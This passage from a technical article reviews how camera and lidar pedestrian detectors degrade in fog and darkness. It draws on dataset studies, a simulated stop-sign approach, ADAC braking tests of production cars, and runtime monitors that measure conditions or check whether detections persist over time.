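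Averaging over several kinds of object can hide or exaggerate the loss for pedestrians. Mahin and colleagues also report the mean of the average precision for cars, buses, trucks and people. For YOLO11m, that mean was slightly higher in fog (0.688) than on clear days (0.682), although its miss rate for people rose from 45% to 55%. Better results for buses and trucks made up the difference, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. At night, the mean fell by 50% to 63%, more than the loss for pedestrians, largely because the detectors did very badly on the 57 buses and 22 trucks in the night images.

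The boxes that the detectors reported at night give little indication of how many people they missed. For YOLOv8m, the share of "person" boxes that marked a real person rose slightly, from 74% on clear days to 78% at night, while its miss rate rose from 46% to 68%. Faster R-CNN missed the fewest people in every condition, but about two thirds of its "person" boxes were wrong even on clear days.

The images show real people on real roads in real weather, which no simulator or test hall offers. However, the clear and bad-weather images come from different collections, so the increase in misses also includes any effect of different streets, cameras and labelling. Testing the detectors on clear images from the second collection would have separated the effect of weather from these other differences. Manufacturers also train their detectors on far more images, including ones taken in bad weather,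 so the losses in a production car could be smaller.

### Whether the confidence scores stay reliable

Mahin and colleagues also tested whether the scores could still be read as probabilities. They used the expected calibration error, which sorts all reported boxes into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its boxes that are right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

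Here nₘ is the number of boxes in bin m and N is the number of boxes in all bins. If a bin has 100 boxes with an average score of 0.8 but only 50 are right, its gap is 0.3. A perfectly calibrated detector has an error of 0.

The YOLO detectors' error stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 in every condition and was slightly lower in fog and at night than on clear days. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.24 in fog, 0.26 at night and 0.28 in rain. DETR's rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.53 in fog and 0.58 at night. Because most of DETR's boxes were wrong, an error that large almost certainly means its scores were much too high.

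DETR's scores also seem to have ranked its boxes poorly. On clear days it found 55% of the people, the same share as YOLO11m, but its average precision was only 0.19, against 0.64 for YOLO11m. About 34% of its "person" boxes were right, so ranking them at random would have given an average precision of about 0.55 times 0.34, or 0.19. A monitor that checked for low scores would get almost no useful information from such a detector.

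YOLO's good calibration result does not cover missed pedestrians, because calibration error is calculated only from reported boxes. Suppose a detector reports four people on a dark street with a score of 0.75 each, and three of those boxes are right. Its calibration error is 0, even if it missed seven other pedestrians. A monitor can therefore use a well-calibrated score to judge whether a reported box is right, but not whether the detector has found everyone. The published errors also combine all four kinds of object, and cars are by far the most common.

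### A simulated drive towards a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, compared detection directly with stopping distance in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They used the driving simulator CARLA, in which a car drove towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). Because the target was not a pedestrian, the results show how detection can fail during an approach but not how often a detector would miss a person.

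At each distance, the researchers averaged the scores that five detectors gave the sign, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, and stay at or above that level for the rest of the approach. A car that takes one second to react needs 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road. The test can therefore identify both late detection and flicker.

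An average of 0.75 is a strict requirement. If one detector reports nothing, the other four must average about 0.94, and if two report nothing, the requirement cannot be met. An average slightly below 0.75 can mean that most of the detectors found the sign.

The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of obstruction. Of the weather and light settings, fog density and sun height had the greatest effect. At every level of obstruction, YOLOv8's average score fell as the fog thickened. Its scores varied most in the densest fog with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction.

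The researchers describe some of the failures in detail:

| Obstruction or alteration | Conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the score reached 0.75 and stayed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked ambulance | Clear day | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Parked ambulance | Night, heavy rain | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Parked ambulance | Night, cloud, moderate fog and rain | about 0 | 11–12 m |
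| Tree | Low sun, fog, extreme rain | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign | Clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign | Low sun, dense fog | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the first row, the weather was clear and a parked ambulance partly blocked the view of the sign. At 48 km/h the car covers 13.4 metres in its one-second reaction time, so if it first recognised the sign at 13.55 metres, it would reach the sign at almost full speed. Adding night, cloud, fog and rain delayed recognition by only about 2 metres more. Most of the delay therefore came from the ambulance, and these cases don't show the effect of fog alone.

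The altered sign, with its colours, contrast and texture changed, gives a clearer comparison. At the stopping distance, dense fog and a low sun reduced the average score from 0.40 to 0.02. Yet the score became reliable slightly earlier in the fog than on the clear day, when it rose and fell several times during the approach. Fog can therefore affect a single approach irregularly, even if it lowers scores on average.

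Flicker appeared at night in heavy rain with the ambulance in the way. The average score reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres before rising above 0.75. Vassilev and colleagues also recorded flicker when a real car approached a sign at 10 miles per hour while a person stood partly in front of it. The average score fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres. In a second drive, at 25 miles per hour, none of the detectors found the sign until the car was closer to it than its stopping distance of 19 metres.

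A simulator can repeat an approach exactly while changing a single condition, which is impossible on a real road. But CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather effects are simplified, and fast driving does not blur the images. The study used the dry-road stopping distance even in heavy rain, although by its own formula a car on a slippery wet road may need about 51 metres. The study doesn't give an overall failure rate. The researchers chose the cases above as examples, and many of the 972 scenarios in the first set caused no difficulty.

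### Six production cars in artificial fog

In 2026, the German motoring club ADAC tested automatic emergency braking, a driver assistance function, in complete production cars. It ran the tests in an indoor hall in Roding, Germany, where the engineering company AVL can produce rain, fog and low sun. For low sun, a spotlight shone through the fog. Each car drove at 30 km/h towards a stationary dummy car or an adult pedestrian dummy crossing its path. 4activeSystems supplied the dummies, and its account, *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, reports that ADAC repeated each run several times and that dense fog caused most of the difficulty.

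None of the six cars completed every scenario without a mistake, according to *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026), a report in the Slovenian car magazine Avto-magazin. The Mercedes-Benz CLA did best and avoided collisions even in dense fog, but in one run it detected the crossing pedestrian, began to brake and then stopped braking for no obvious reason.

The Nio EL6, which has both radar and a camera, did reasonably well overall, but in fog with visibility below 20 metres it reacted inadequately or not at all. Tesla's system, which uses only cameras, coped with rain and light fog, but in harder conditions it detected the obstacle or warned the driver without braking. The BYD had weaknesses in nearly all conditions and practically stopped reacting in heavy rain and dense fog. It also did not warn the driver that the system was limited or no longer working.

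These outcomes resemble the four kinds of degradation, but the test cannot show what happened inside each car. The Tesla may have detected the obstacle with enough confidence for a warning but not for braking, or its designers may have chosen to leave braking to the driver in such conditions. The CLA may have stopped detecting the pedestrian for a few frames, or its software may have predicted that the pedestrian would move out of the car's path.

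The Nio's failure is surprising because fog barely weakens radar, which should still have registered at least the stationary car. The system may need the camera to confirm an obstacle before it brakes fully, a common way to prevent false braking. If so, fog could disable the braking by disabling the camera alone. A pedestrian at the car's stopping distance of 9 metres keeps about 26% of her contrast in the camera image when visibility is 20 metres, but only 7% when it is 10 metres. Whether the camera still had enough information therefore depends on the density of the fog in the failed runs.

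Avto-magazin concludes that more sensors do not necessarily give better results. The comparison between the Nio and the Tesla supports this only weakly, because the two cars also differ in software, cameras and braking rules. A fairer test would compare the same car with its radar on and off.

The hall test covers everything from the sensor to the brakes, unlike the dataset and the simulation. It also tests what the driver is told, which differed between the Tesla and the BYD. A driver who gets a warning can still brake, but the BYD's driver had no reason to suspect that the function had stopped working.

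The test covered only six cars at a single low speed. At 50 km/h, a car needs 21 metres to stop, so in fog with 20 metres' visibility a camera would have to detect a pedestrian when less than 5% of her contrast remained. A car that barely stopped in time in the test hall would probably hit her at that speed. Artificial fog can also have different droplet sizes from natural fog and so affect the sensors differently. The results show that these failures occur in cars on sale, but not how often drivers will encounter them.

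### Reflective clothing at night

ADAC published a second test in October 2026, this one conducted in darkness without fog. It compared how the automatic emergency braking in the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra reacted to dummies in different clothes. *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), the club's press release, calls the results a dangerous safety gap.

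| Dummy and clothing | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
| Adult in standard reflective work clothing | Nearly all reacted too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothing | All six detected the child |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school satchel | Nearly all failed |

Only the Mercedes detected a child in reflective clothing who ran into the road from behind a parked car, and it avoided the collision. WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026) points out that road workers and rescue crews wear the kind of work clothing that most of the cars failed to detect.

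The cars did better with the child in dark clothing, so lack of light cannot explain these results. ADAC suspects that the sensors recorded the dummies but the software failed to classify them as pedestrians. If so, better training could correct the problem. ADAC expects that software updates could fix many of the failures.

Another possibility is that bright strips overexpose parts of the image while the rest of the body stays dark, so the camera records stripes without a human outline. A vest might cause less trouble because it leaves the arms and legs uncovered. The test did not examine either explanation. It also changed the child's clothing and satchel at the same time, so the satchel may have contributed by altering the child's shape.

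Hesse (2026) reports in *ADAC-Studie* that the tests followed Euro NCAP's night-time procedures, but that ADAC determined a separate reference speed for each car. The results therefore compare how each car reacted to different kinds of clothing, but don't rank the cars against each other.

ADAC still strongly advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing, because human drivers see it much earlier. According to police figures in WinFuture's report, drivers notice a person at about 25 metres in dark clothing, 40 metres in light clothing and up to 140 metres with reflective material. Emergency braking is a backup for when the driver fails to act, so the benefit to the driver outweighs the system's poorer performance with reflective clothing.

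This result is a problem for monitors that check light, visibility or image contrast. On a clear night with a brightly reflecting pedestrian, they would show nothing unusual. They could register that it is dark, but it was equally dark when the same cars detected the child in dark clothes.

### Euro NCAP's robustness conditions

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has tested emergency braking at night since 2016. According to WinFuture, it has not yet tested it with different kinds of clothing. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the 2026 rating rewards driver assistance systems for working consistently under realistic variation, whereas earlier tests measured performance under ideal conditions.

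Euro NCAP's new rating widens the range of values within each test scenario and adds "robustness layers", which are controlled changes to a standard scenario. A car that brakes for a dummy in the standard test may have to do so again after such a change. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has applied since January 2026, with a revised version in July.

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how the layers affect the sensors' ability to detect and track objects. When a car fails to brake, such measurements can help to show whether a sensor lost the dummy or the software tracked it but did not trigger braking. A braking test cannot show this, and ADAC's hall test left the question open for the Tesla and the Nio.

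On a test track, engineers know where the dummy is at every moment, so they can measure the distance at which detection begins and compare it with the stopping distance. They can also repeat a run with the same car and one change. But a track test covers only the variations its designers thought of, and manufacturers know the procedure in advance and can tune their systems to it. All six cars in ADAC's night test detected a child in dark clothing, and nearly all failed when the child wore reflective clothing and carried a satchel.

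## Monitors that measure driving conditions

A condition monitor measures the fog, the light or the general appearance of the scene, and raises an alarm if tests have not shown the detector to be dependable in such conditions. Because it does not use the detections, it can raise an alarm before any pedestrian comes into view.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks that can run before the detector processes an image. One compares the driving conditions with limits that engineers have set, and the other compares the image with the detector's training images.

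The limits on driving conditions usually come from the operational design domain. According to *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), an automated driving system should not start outside its domain, and should begin a safe fallback if it meets unsuitable conditions on the way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a trained model covers that domain only approximately. A car may therefore be allowed to drive in light fog at dusk even though its detector was trained on few such images.

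### Estimating visibility from lost contrast

A camera can measure fog by watching how an object's brightness changes as the car approaches it. Take a dark road sign with a brightness of 60 in clear air, in fog with a brightness of 200 and a visibility of 50 metres:

| Distance | Recorded brightness | Difference from the fog |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 187 | 13 |
| 30 m | 177 | 23 |
| 20 m | 158 | 42 |
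| 10 m | 123 | 77 |

The difference grows by a factor of about 1.8 every 10 metres. Dividing the natural logarithm of that factor by 10 gives a fog density β of about 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres. A single reading would not be enough, because a dark sign in thick fog can look the same as a pale sign in thin fog.

*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to many landmarks at once. A stereo camera, which has two lenses, measures the distance to each landmark. The software uses only landmarks that appear in at least four stored frames, and it needs at least 15 such landmarks. It then looks for the fog density, fog brightness and true landmark brightnesses that together best fit the readings. Older methods estimated the fog's brightness first, so any error in it carried over into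 the density estimate.

In simulated fog with visibilities of 30 to 80 metres, the typical error in β was between 9% and 21%, depending on the dataset. At a true visibility of 50 metres, a 20% error in β would produce a reading of 42 or 62 metres. The researchers also recorded over 40 minutes of driving in real fog near Edinburgh. They had no measurements of the true visibility there, so they could only judge whether the estimates looked plausible. The method separated thin fog from thick fog better than older methods did, and it responded when the fog suddenly thickened.

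The method works only in daylight and updates its estimate only after the car has moved at least 5 metres. It became unreliable in countryside with few distinct features and among vehicles moving at similar speeds. In one simulated town with 30 metres of visibility, the software lost track of the landmarks and produced no estimate. A monitor should therefore treat a missing estimate as a reason for an alarm.

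### Brightness and sharpness

Simpler signals need only one image and very little computing. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, uses several of them to find difficult images for testing pedestrian detectors:

| Signal | What the software calculates | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness | Average value of all pixels | Night or low light, if low |
| Dark-pixel ratio | Share of pixels that are dark | Night or low light, if high |
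| Bright-pixel ratio | Share of pixels that are very bright | Glare, if high and combined with strong contrast |
| Sharpness | Variance of the Laplacian | Motion blur, if low |

The Laplacian compares each pixel with its neighbours. It is large at edges and close to zero on smooth surfaces, so its variance is high in an image with many crisp edges. Fog lowers the variance. If fog shrinks every brightness difference to 17%, the variance falls to about 3% of what it was. But the variance is also low for an empty road under a plain sky, and noise in a dark image raises it by creating false edges. A monitor that relied on sharpness alone could therefore rate a noisy night image as good.

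The choice of threshold matters as much as the signal. Hüger set the sharpness threshold at 14.73 to mark the least sharp 10% of 1,000 recorded images, regardless of how well the detector worked on them. In the 200 images that Hüger ranked as riskiest, a small YOLO detector missed 87.6% of the pedestrians in blurred images and 87.3% of those in the whole set. The blur signal was therefore almost no help in predicting misses in this sample, although only 21 of the images were blurred and most of the set was difficult for other reasons. The low-light signals marked only two of the 1,000 images, so they remain largely untested here. Hüger designed the procedure for selecting test images, so a carmaker would have to set new thresholds for use on the road.

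### Reading fog from lidar echoes

Lidar can measure fog at night as well, using the false echoes from droplets near the sensor. Vargas Rivero, Gerbich and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* that a car use its own lidar this way to check whether it is inside its domain.

*Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) uses the echoes to estimate the maximum detection range in metres. A neural network first separates fog points from points on solid objects. The software keeps the fog points between 0.5 and 3 metres from the sensor and plots the logarithm of their strength against distance. Because the light crosses the fog twice, the points fall along a line with a slope of −2β, where β is the fog density. The software calculates β from the slope, smooths it over 11 scans, and divides 3.912 by the result to get the range.

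On a closed track in heavy fog, two recordings gave fog densities of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which correspond to a visibility of 17 to 19 metres. Lee describes this as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, but the constant used to calculate it, 3.912, corresponds to 2%. At 5%, visibility in the same fog is about 14 metres. A carmaker that set its limits by the 5% definition but measured by the 2% definition would overestimate visibility by about 30%.

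In six fog runs, Lee also compared estimates with the distance at which the lidar first detected an object, and the average error was 1.99 metres. That figure comes from a small statistical model fitted to the other runs, so it doesn't show how accurate the formula is by itself. The estimate also concerns the lidar's range, and a camera beside it may stop detecting a pedestrian before or after the lidar does.

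The method needs adjustment for each type of lidar. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, one lidar began to register echoes from the air when visibility fell below 2,500 metres, and another did so below 800 metres. A third registered almost none, so a lack of fog echoes from that lidar would not show that the air was clear.

### Weather classifiers and unfamiliar images

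A neural network can learn to recognise weather from labelled images instead of calculating a physical quantity. *Style-Based Neural Architectures for Real-Time Weather Classification* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 120,000 images of sun, rain, snow and fog. It used only the first nine layers of a standard network, because the deeper layers learn to ignore the differences in contrast and colour that reveal the weather.

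The classifier achieved an F1 score of 98.8% on test images from its own collection. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. On four other collections, the classifier scored between 79% and 94%. These lower figures are a better guide to its performance on the road, where the streets and the car's camera will differ from those in the training collection. The four labels are also too coarse for a safety decision. "Fog" covers visibilities of both 800 and 20 metres. There is no label for darkness or for rain and fog together.

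Ünal and colleagues tested a more flexible approach using vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Engineers can add a new condition by describing it in the prompt, without retraining the model. The study's main dataset covers 232 features of the driving environment, including 12 weather conditions. Most of its images show daytime scenes, so it is a weak test for foggy nights.

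All these methods detect conditions named in advance, whereas a detector of unfamiliar images flags any large departure from the training data. Dario and colleagues' version calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. It learns the usual range of each property from the training images and rejects a new image if any of them is extreme.

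It is difficult to decide how much an image must differ from familiar ones to count as unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps. A neural network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times, with no step clearly separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

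### From a measurement to an alarm

A visibility of 80 metres is a reason for an alarm only if the detector performs too poorly at that visibility in the current light. Engineers can test the detector in many combinations of fog and light and mark those in which it meets a set requirement. The line between the combinations that pass and those that fail is the detector's capability boundary. While the car is driving, the monitor estimates the current conditions and checks which side of the boundary they are on.

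These tests have to vary fog and darkness together, because a detector that works in each condition alone may fail when they are combined. Testing every combination of nine levels each of fog, low light and rain requires 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 complete evaluations of the detector.

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents ALONSO, a method that finds the boundary with far fewer tests. The team edited 7,481 labelled street images to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground. The streets and vehicles stayed the same, so any change in the detector's results came from the edits. The strongest fog corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres and the middle level to 100 metres.

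For each test, the researchers applied one combination to all the images, ran the detector and calculated its F1 score for vehicles. The detector passed if the score was at least 0.65. They did not test pedestrian detection.

After 11 initial tests on a three-factor grid, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score for every untested combination and the uncertainty of that estimate. From these it calculates the probability p that the detector would pass. ALONSO measures how uncertain each outcome is as p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when a pass or a fail is nearly certain. It adds this up over all untested combinations and chooses the test that should reduce the total most, which favors tests that also make the outcomes of similar combinations more certain.

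In one simpler example with only fog and low light, the model estimated a 54% chance that the detector YOLO11s would pass at a visibility of 100 metres and the second-darkest light level. The detector narrowly failed that test, scoring 0.643. It passed a later test in the same darkness but slightly thinner fog, scoring 0.668. The boundary at that light level is therefore at a visibility of about 107 metres.

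ALONSO stops testing when the outcome is uncertain for at most a tenth of the grid in three successive updates. For grids with three factors, it needed about 69 of the 729 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it misclassified at most 5% each of the passing and failing combinations. In each of the other two runs, it missed one failing combination, which exceeded 5% because the detector failed in only six or thirteen combinations.

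### Every detector has its own boundary

Li and colleagues compared three detectors on the same images:

| Detector | F1 in clear conditions | F1 in darkest setting with 100 m visibility | Combinations passed, out of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s scored highest in clear conditions but was the only detector to fail in the dark and foggy setting. In 62.5% of all combinations, at least one detector passed and at least one failed. Using one detector's boundary to predict another's results produced wrong predictions 34.5% of the time, compared with about 1% when using the detector's own boundary.

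The size of this disagreement depends partly on the requirement. RT-DETR-L was barely above the required 0.65 even in clear conditions, so a small loss made it fail. YOLO11s and Faster R-CNN disagreed in only 19% of the combinations, but that is still too often for a carmaker to reuse an old boundary after replacing the detector. A software update that retrains the detector could also move the boundary.

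The boundary also depends on the street. In three consecutive images from one drive, all with the same moderate fog and slightly reduced light, YOLO11s found two, one and then two of the four vehicles. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and returned to 0.67. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict the boundary for a new image from similar images on the same drive. The prediction was right for 78% of the weather settings, and for 82% after four tests on the new image. Those tests require images with labelled vehicles, which a car on the road does not have.

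Predictions were worse for a stretch of road that the researchers had left out. Copying the results of the most similar image was wrong for 38.7% of the settings, only slightly better than the 42.5% for copying the results of a random image from the same drive. A boundary from one set of streets may therefore be unreliable on another.

Engineers would also need a stricter requirement for pedestrians, because a detector with no false detections reaches an F1 score of 0.65 even if it misses 52% of the vehicles. A requirement based on the share of pedestrians detected while the car still has room to stop would be more relevant to safety. Engineers would have to work out where a real night falls on the study's low-light scale and check whether results from edited images hold in natural weather.

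The alarm needs a margin because the measured conditions can be wrong. If the boundary is at 107 metres and the estimate of fog density can be 20% too low, a true visibility of 107 metres may be measured as 134 metres. The alarm would therefore have to start at a reading of 134 metres. Readings near the limit can also cross it repeatedly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that a system may then move in and out of its domain many times without detecting it. Ending the alarm at a higher visibility than the one that starts it would prevent rapid switching.

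### When conditions and detection disagree

A car travelling at 50 km/h in clear air may approach a patch of fog that starts 5 metres ahead and has a visibility of 20 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 25 metres from the car, 5% of her contrast reaches the camera. Lee's method measures the air within 3 metres of the lidar, so it reports no fog. When the car enters the patch, the pedestrian is 20 metres away, but the car needs 21 metres to stop. The method also smooths its readings over 11 scans, which delays the alarm further. The method of Ding and colleagues can do better because it uses landmarks further along the road, but it assumes that the fog around them is even, so its estimate would mix the clear air with the patch.

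An unlit crossing on a bright street causes a similar problem within a single image. If the crossing fills 3% of the image and its brightness drops from 100 to 10, the image's mean brightness falls by less than 3 steps out of 255, and the dark-pixel ratio rises by at most 3 percentage points. Measuring each part of the image separately would reveal the dark area, especially if the monitor concentrated on the car's planned path. But it would also raise alarms for black vans and deep shadows, unless the monitor could tell them apart from a badly lit road.

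The detector can miss a pedestrian dressed in black even when the monitor correctly classifies conditions as acceptable, because measurements of fog and street lighting don't account for clothing. A capability boundary doesn't solve this either, because it describes average performance over many people. If a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in a given light, people in dark clothes are likely to be overrepresented among the 5% it misses. Mahin and colleagues show a night image in which the detector finds a nearby vehicle but misses pedestrians.

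The opposite error occurs when an image looks unusual but the detector handles it well. Dario and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. They added three levels of artificial fog to 2,212 images and counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, marked it inaccurately or reported a false one. Their results give these rates for the check based on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges:

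| Fog | Images with an error | Share of these rejected | Share of correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% | 94% |

The monitor rejected more images as the fog thickened, but at each fog level it rejected images the detector got right about as often as images it got wrong. It measured the fog and gave almost no information about which images the detector had failed on. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of all images, although the detector was right on 71% of them.

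The same check was more useful against heavy image noise, which also occurs in darkness. The monitor rejected every noisy image, and the detector made errors on 82% of them, so most alarms were justified. A condition alarm is more useful when the condition does more harm to the particular detector.

A monitor would still make errors even with a better measure of unfamiliarity. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one, which rejected every image from outside the training data and accepted every familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, the monitor let through more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. When the images had altered brightness or blur, the monitor let through more errors and also rejected many correct answers. These tests used image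 classification, but monitors for pedestrian detection can make the same two kinds of error. A condition monitor can warn the car before a pedestrian appears, because bad conditions make a miss more likely, but it cannot determine whether the detector has missed a pedestrian who is already in front of the car.

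## Monitors that check whether detections persist over time

Comparing successive frames can sometimes reveal that the detector has missed a pedestrian, because people do not vanish between frames. At 10 frames per second, a walking person moves about 14 centimetres from one frame to the next, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. If the detector reports a pedestrian 25 metres ahead in one frame, nobody in the next, and the same pedestrian in the one after, it almost certainly missed her in the middle frame. This check needs no labelled images because it uses only the detector's own output.

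*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) tested two simple rules of this kind on video of vehicles in a street at night. One rule flagged vehicles that disappeared briefly and came back, and the other flagged vehicles that appeared only briefly. The researchers inspected 50 flagged cases for each rule and found detector errors in 96% of the cases for the first rule and 88% for the second. Some of these errors involved boxes with very high scores, which a monitor that flags low scores would have missed. The inspection covered only flagged cases, so it doesn't show how many errors the rules missed.

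Rules that check whether detections persist over time need frequent images. The same researchers did not use them on an automated-driving dataset with only two images per second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres between images, and a pedestrian can disappear behind a parked van in that time.

### A rule in temporal logic

Engineers need an exact rule to check persistence automatically, and they can write one in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. It adds operators such as "always" and "until" to the "and", "not" and "if … then" of ordinary logic. Older versions describe a fixed set of measurements, such as speed and distance, but the number of objects in a detector's output changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) handles this because its formulas can refer to all the objects in a video frame and to their attributes, such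 as class and confidence score (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022, *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*).

Mallick and colleagues used TQTL to write a rule for pedestrian detection in fog and at night. A person whom the detector reports with a score of at least 0.3 must keep a score above 0.25 over the next 4 frames:

□ x. ∀id@x: (C(x, id) = Pedestrian ∧ P(x, id) ≥ 0.3) → □ y. (x ≤ y ≤ x + 4 → (C(y, id) = Pedestrian ∧ P(y, id) > 0.25))

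The box □ means "always", and the letter after it names a frame so the rest of the formula can refer to that frame. ∀id@x means "for every object in frame x". C is the object's class, P is its score, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The researchers chose low thresholds because detectors perform worse in bad conditions.

The formula is either true or false for a given sequence, but its robustness value also shows by how much. The monitor calculates that value from the inside out:

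| Part of the formula | Its value |
|---|---|
| Score is at least c | Score minus c |
| Not A | −A |
| A and B | The smaller of A and B |
| If A then B | The larger of −A and B |
| Always A | The smallest value of A in any frame |

Suppose a pedestrian gets these scores in five successive frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
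| Score − 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

In frame 1, the "if" part has a value of 0.62 − 0.3 = 0.32. The "then" part takes the smallest value in the bottom row, 0.03. The rule's value at frame 1 is the larger of −0.32 and 0.03, which is 0.03. Starting from any other frame gives at least 0.03, so the robustness value of the whole sequence is 0.03, which means the detector narrowly satisfies the rule.

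If the detector loses the pedestrian in frame 3, her score there is 0 and the smallest margin becomes −0.25. The larger of −0.32 and −0.25 is −0.25, so the sequence violates the rule. Losing her in all the remaining frames would also give −0.25, because a score cannot fall below 0, so the value does not distinguish a brief gap from a long one.

### Evaluating the rule while the car drives

Mallick and colleagues evaluated their rule with PerceMon (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), a program that can process detections as they arrive. It stores recent frames in a queue just long enough to cover how far back and ahead the formula refers, and it evaluates the formula again with each new frame.

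If a rule refers to future frames, the monitor must wait for them before it can fully evaluate the rule. At 10 images per second, the complete result for a frame under the 4-frame rule comes 0.4 seconds later, when a car at 50 km/h has travelled another 5.6 metres. Engineers could avoid the wait by rewriting the rule to refer to past frames, so that a person who scored at least 0.3 in any of the last 4 frames must score above 0.25 in the current one. This version forbids the same sequences of scores but triggers the alarm in the frame where the score drops.

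Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to a simulated automated car. In one scene a cyclist crossed a badly lit road after sunset, and in another a partly hidden pedestrian stepped into the road. Checking a rule about consistent detections took 0.014 milliseconds per frame with an average of 5 objects and 0.54 milliseconds with 10. Both times are negligible compared with the time a detector needs, but doubling the number of objects increased the time almost fortyfold, so a crowded crossing could take far longer. The experiment did not measure how many detection failures the rules caught.

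### Ten dashcam clips

Mallick and colleagues applied their rule to ten short, unlabeled dashcam clips from YouTube, each showing a pedestrian crossing in front of the car in fog or at night. They compared a standard YOLO detector with IA-YOLO, which adjusts each image before detection.

| Clip | Standard YOLO | IA-YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Fog 1 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fog 2 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| Fog 3 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
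| Fog 4 | −0.25 | 0.51 |
| Night 1 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Night 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Night 3 | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Night 4 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Night 5 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Night 6 | −0.25 | 0.18 |

Standard YOLO violated the rule in all four foggy clips and two of the six night clips. IA-YOLO satisfied it in all ten, although the researchers mention some cases where it failed to keep the required score in one of the consecutive frames.

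If both detectors were equally steady, one of them would win all ten comparisons by luck only about once in 500 trials, so the result is good evidence that IA-YOLO is steadier on clips like these. It is much weaker evidence about fog and darkness in general, because the researchers selected the clips themselves and did not measure visibility or light. Without labels, they also could not count the pedestrians that either detector missed.

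The experiment compared two detectors on recordings, and no vehicle responded to an alarm. It therefore doesn't show whether the monitor would report a violation early enough for a vehicle to brake, or how often the rule would raise a false alarm in ordinary driving. The researchers suggest saving computing time by running the image filters only on frames where the monitor reports a violation, but they had not yet tested this.

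### How IA-YOLO adjusts the image

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2021) introduced IA-YOLO in *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions*. IA-YOLO applies six filters to each image, then a YOLOv3 detector searches the result for objects. The filters adjust fog, white balance, gamma (which brightens or darkens), contrast, tone and sharpness. A small network with only 165,000 weights chooses their 15 settings from a copy of the image shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and the software applies the filters to the full-size image.

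The defogging filter reverses the fog equation:

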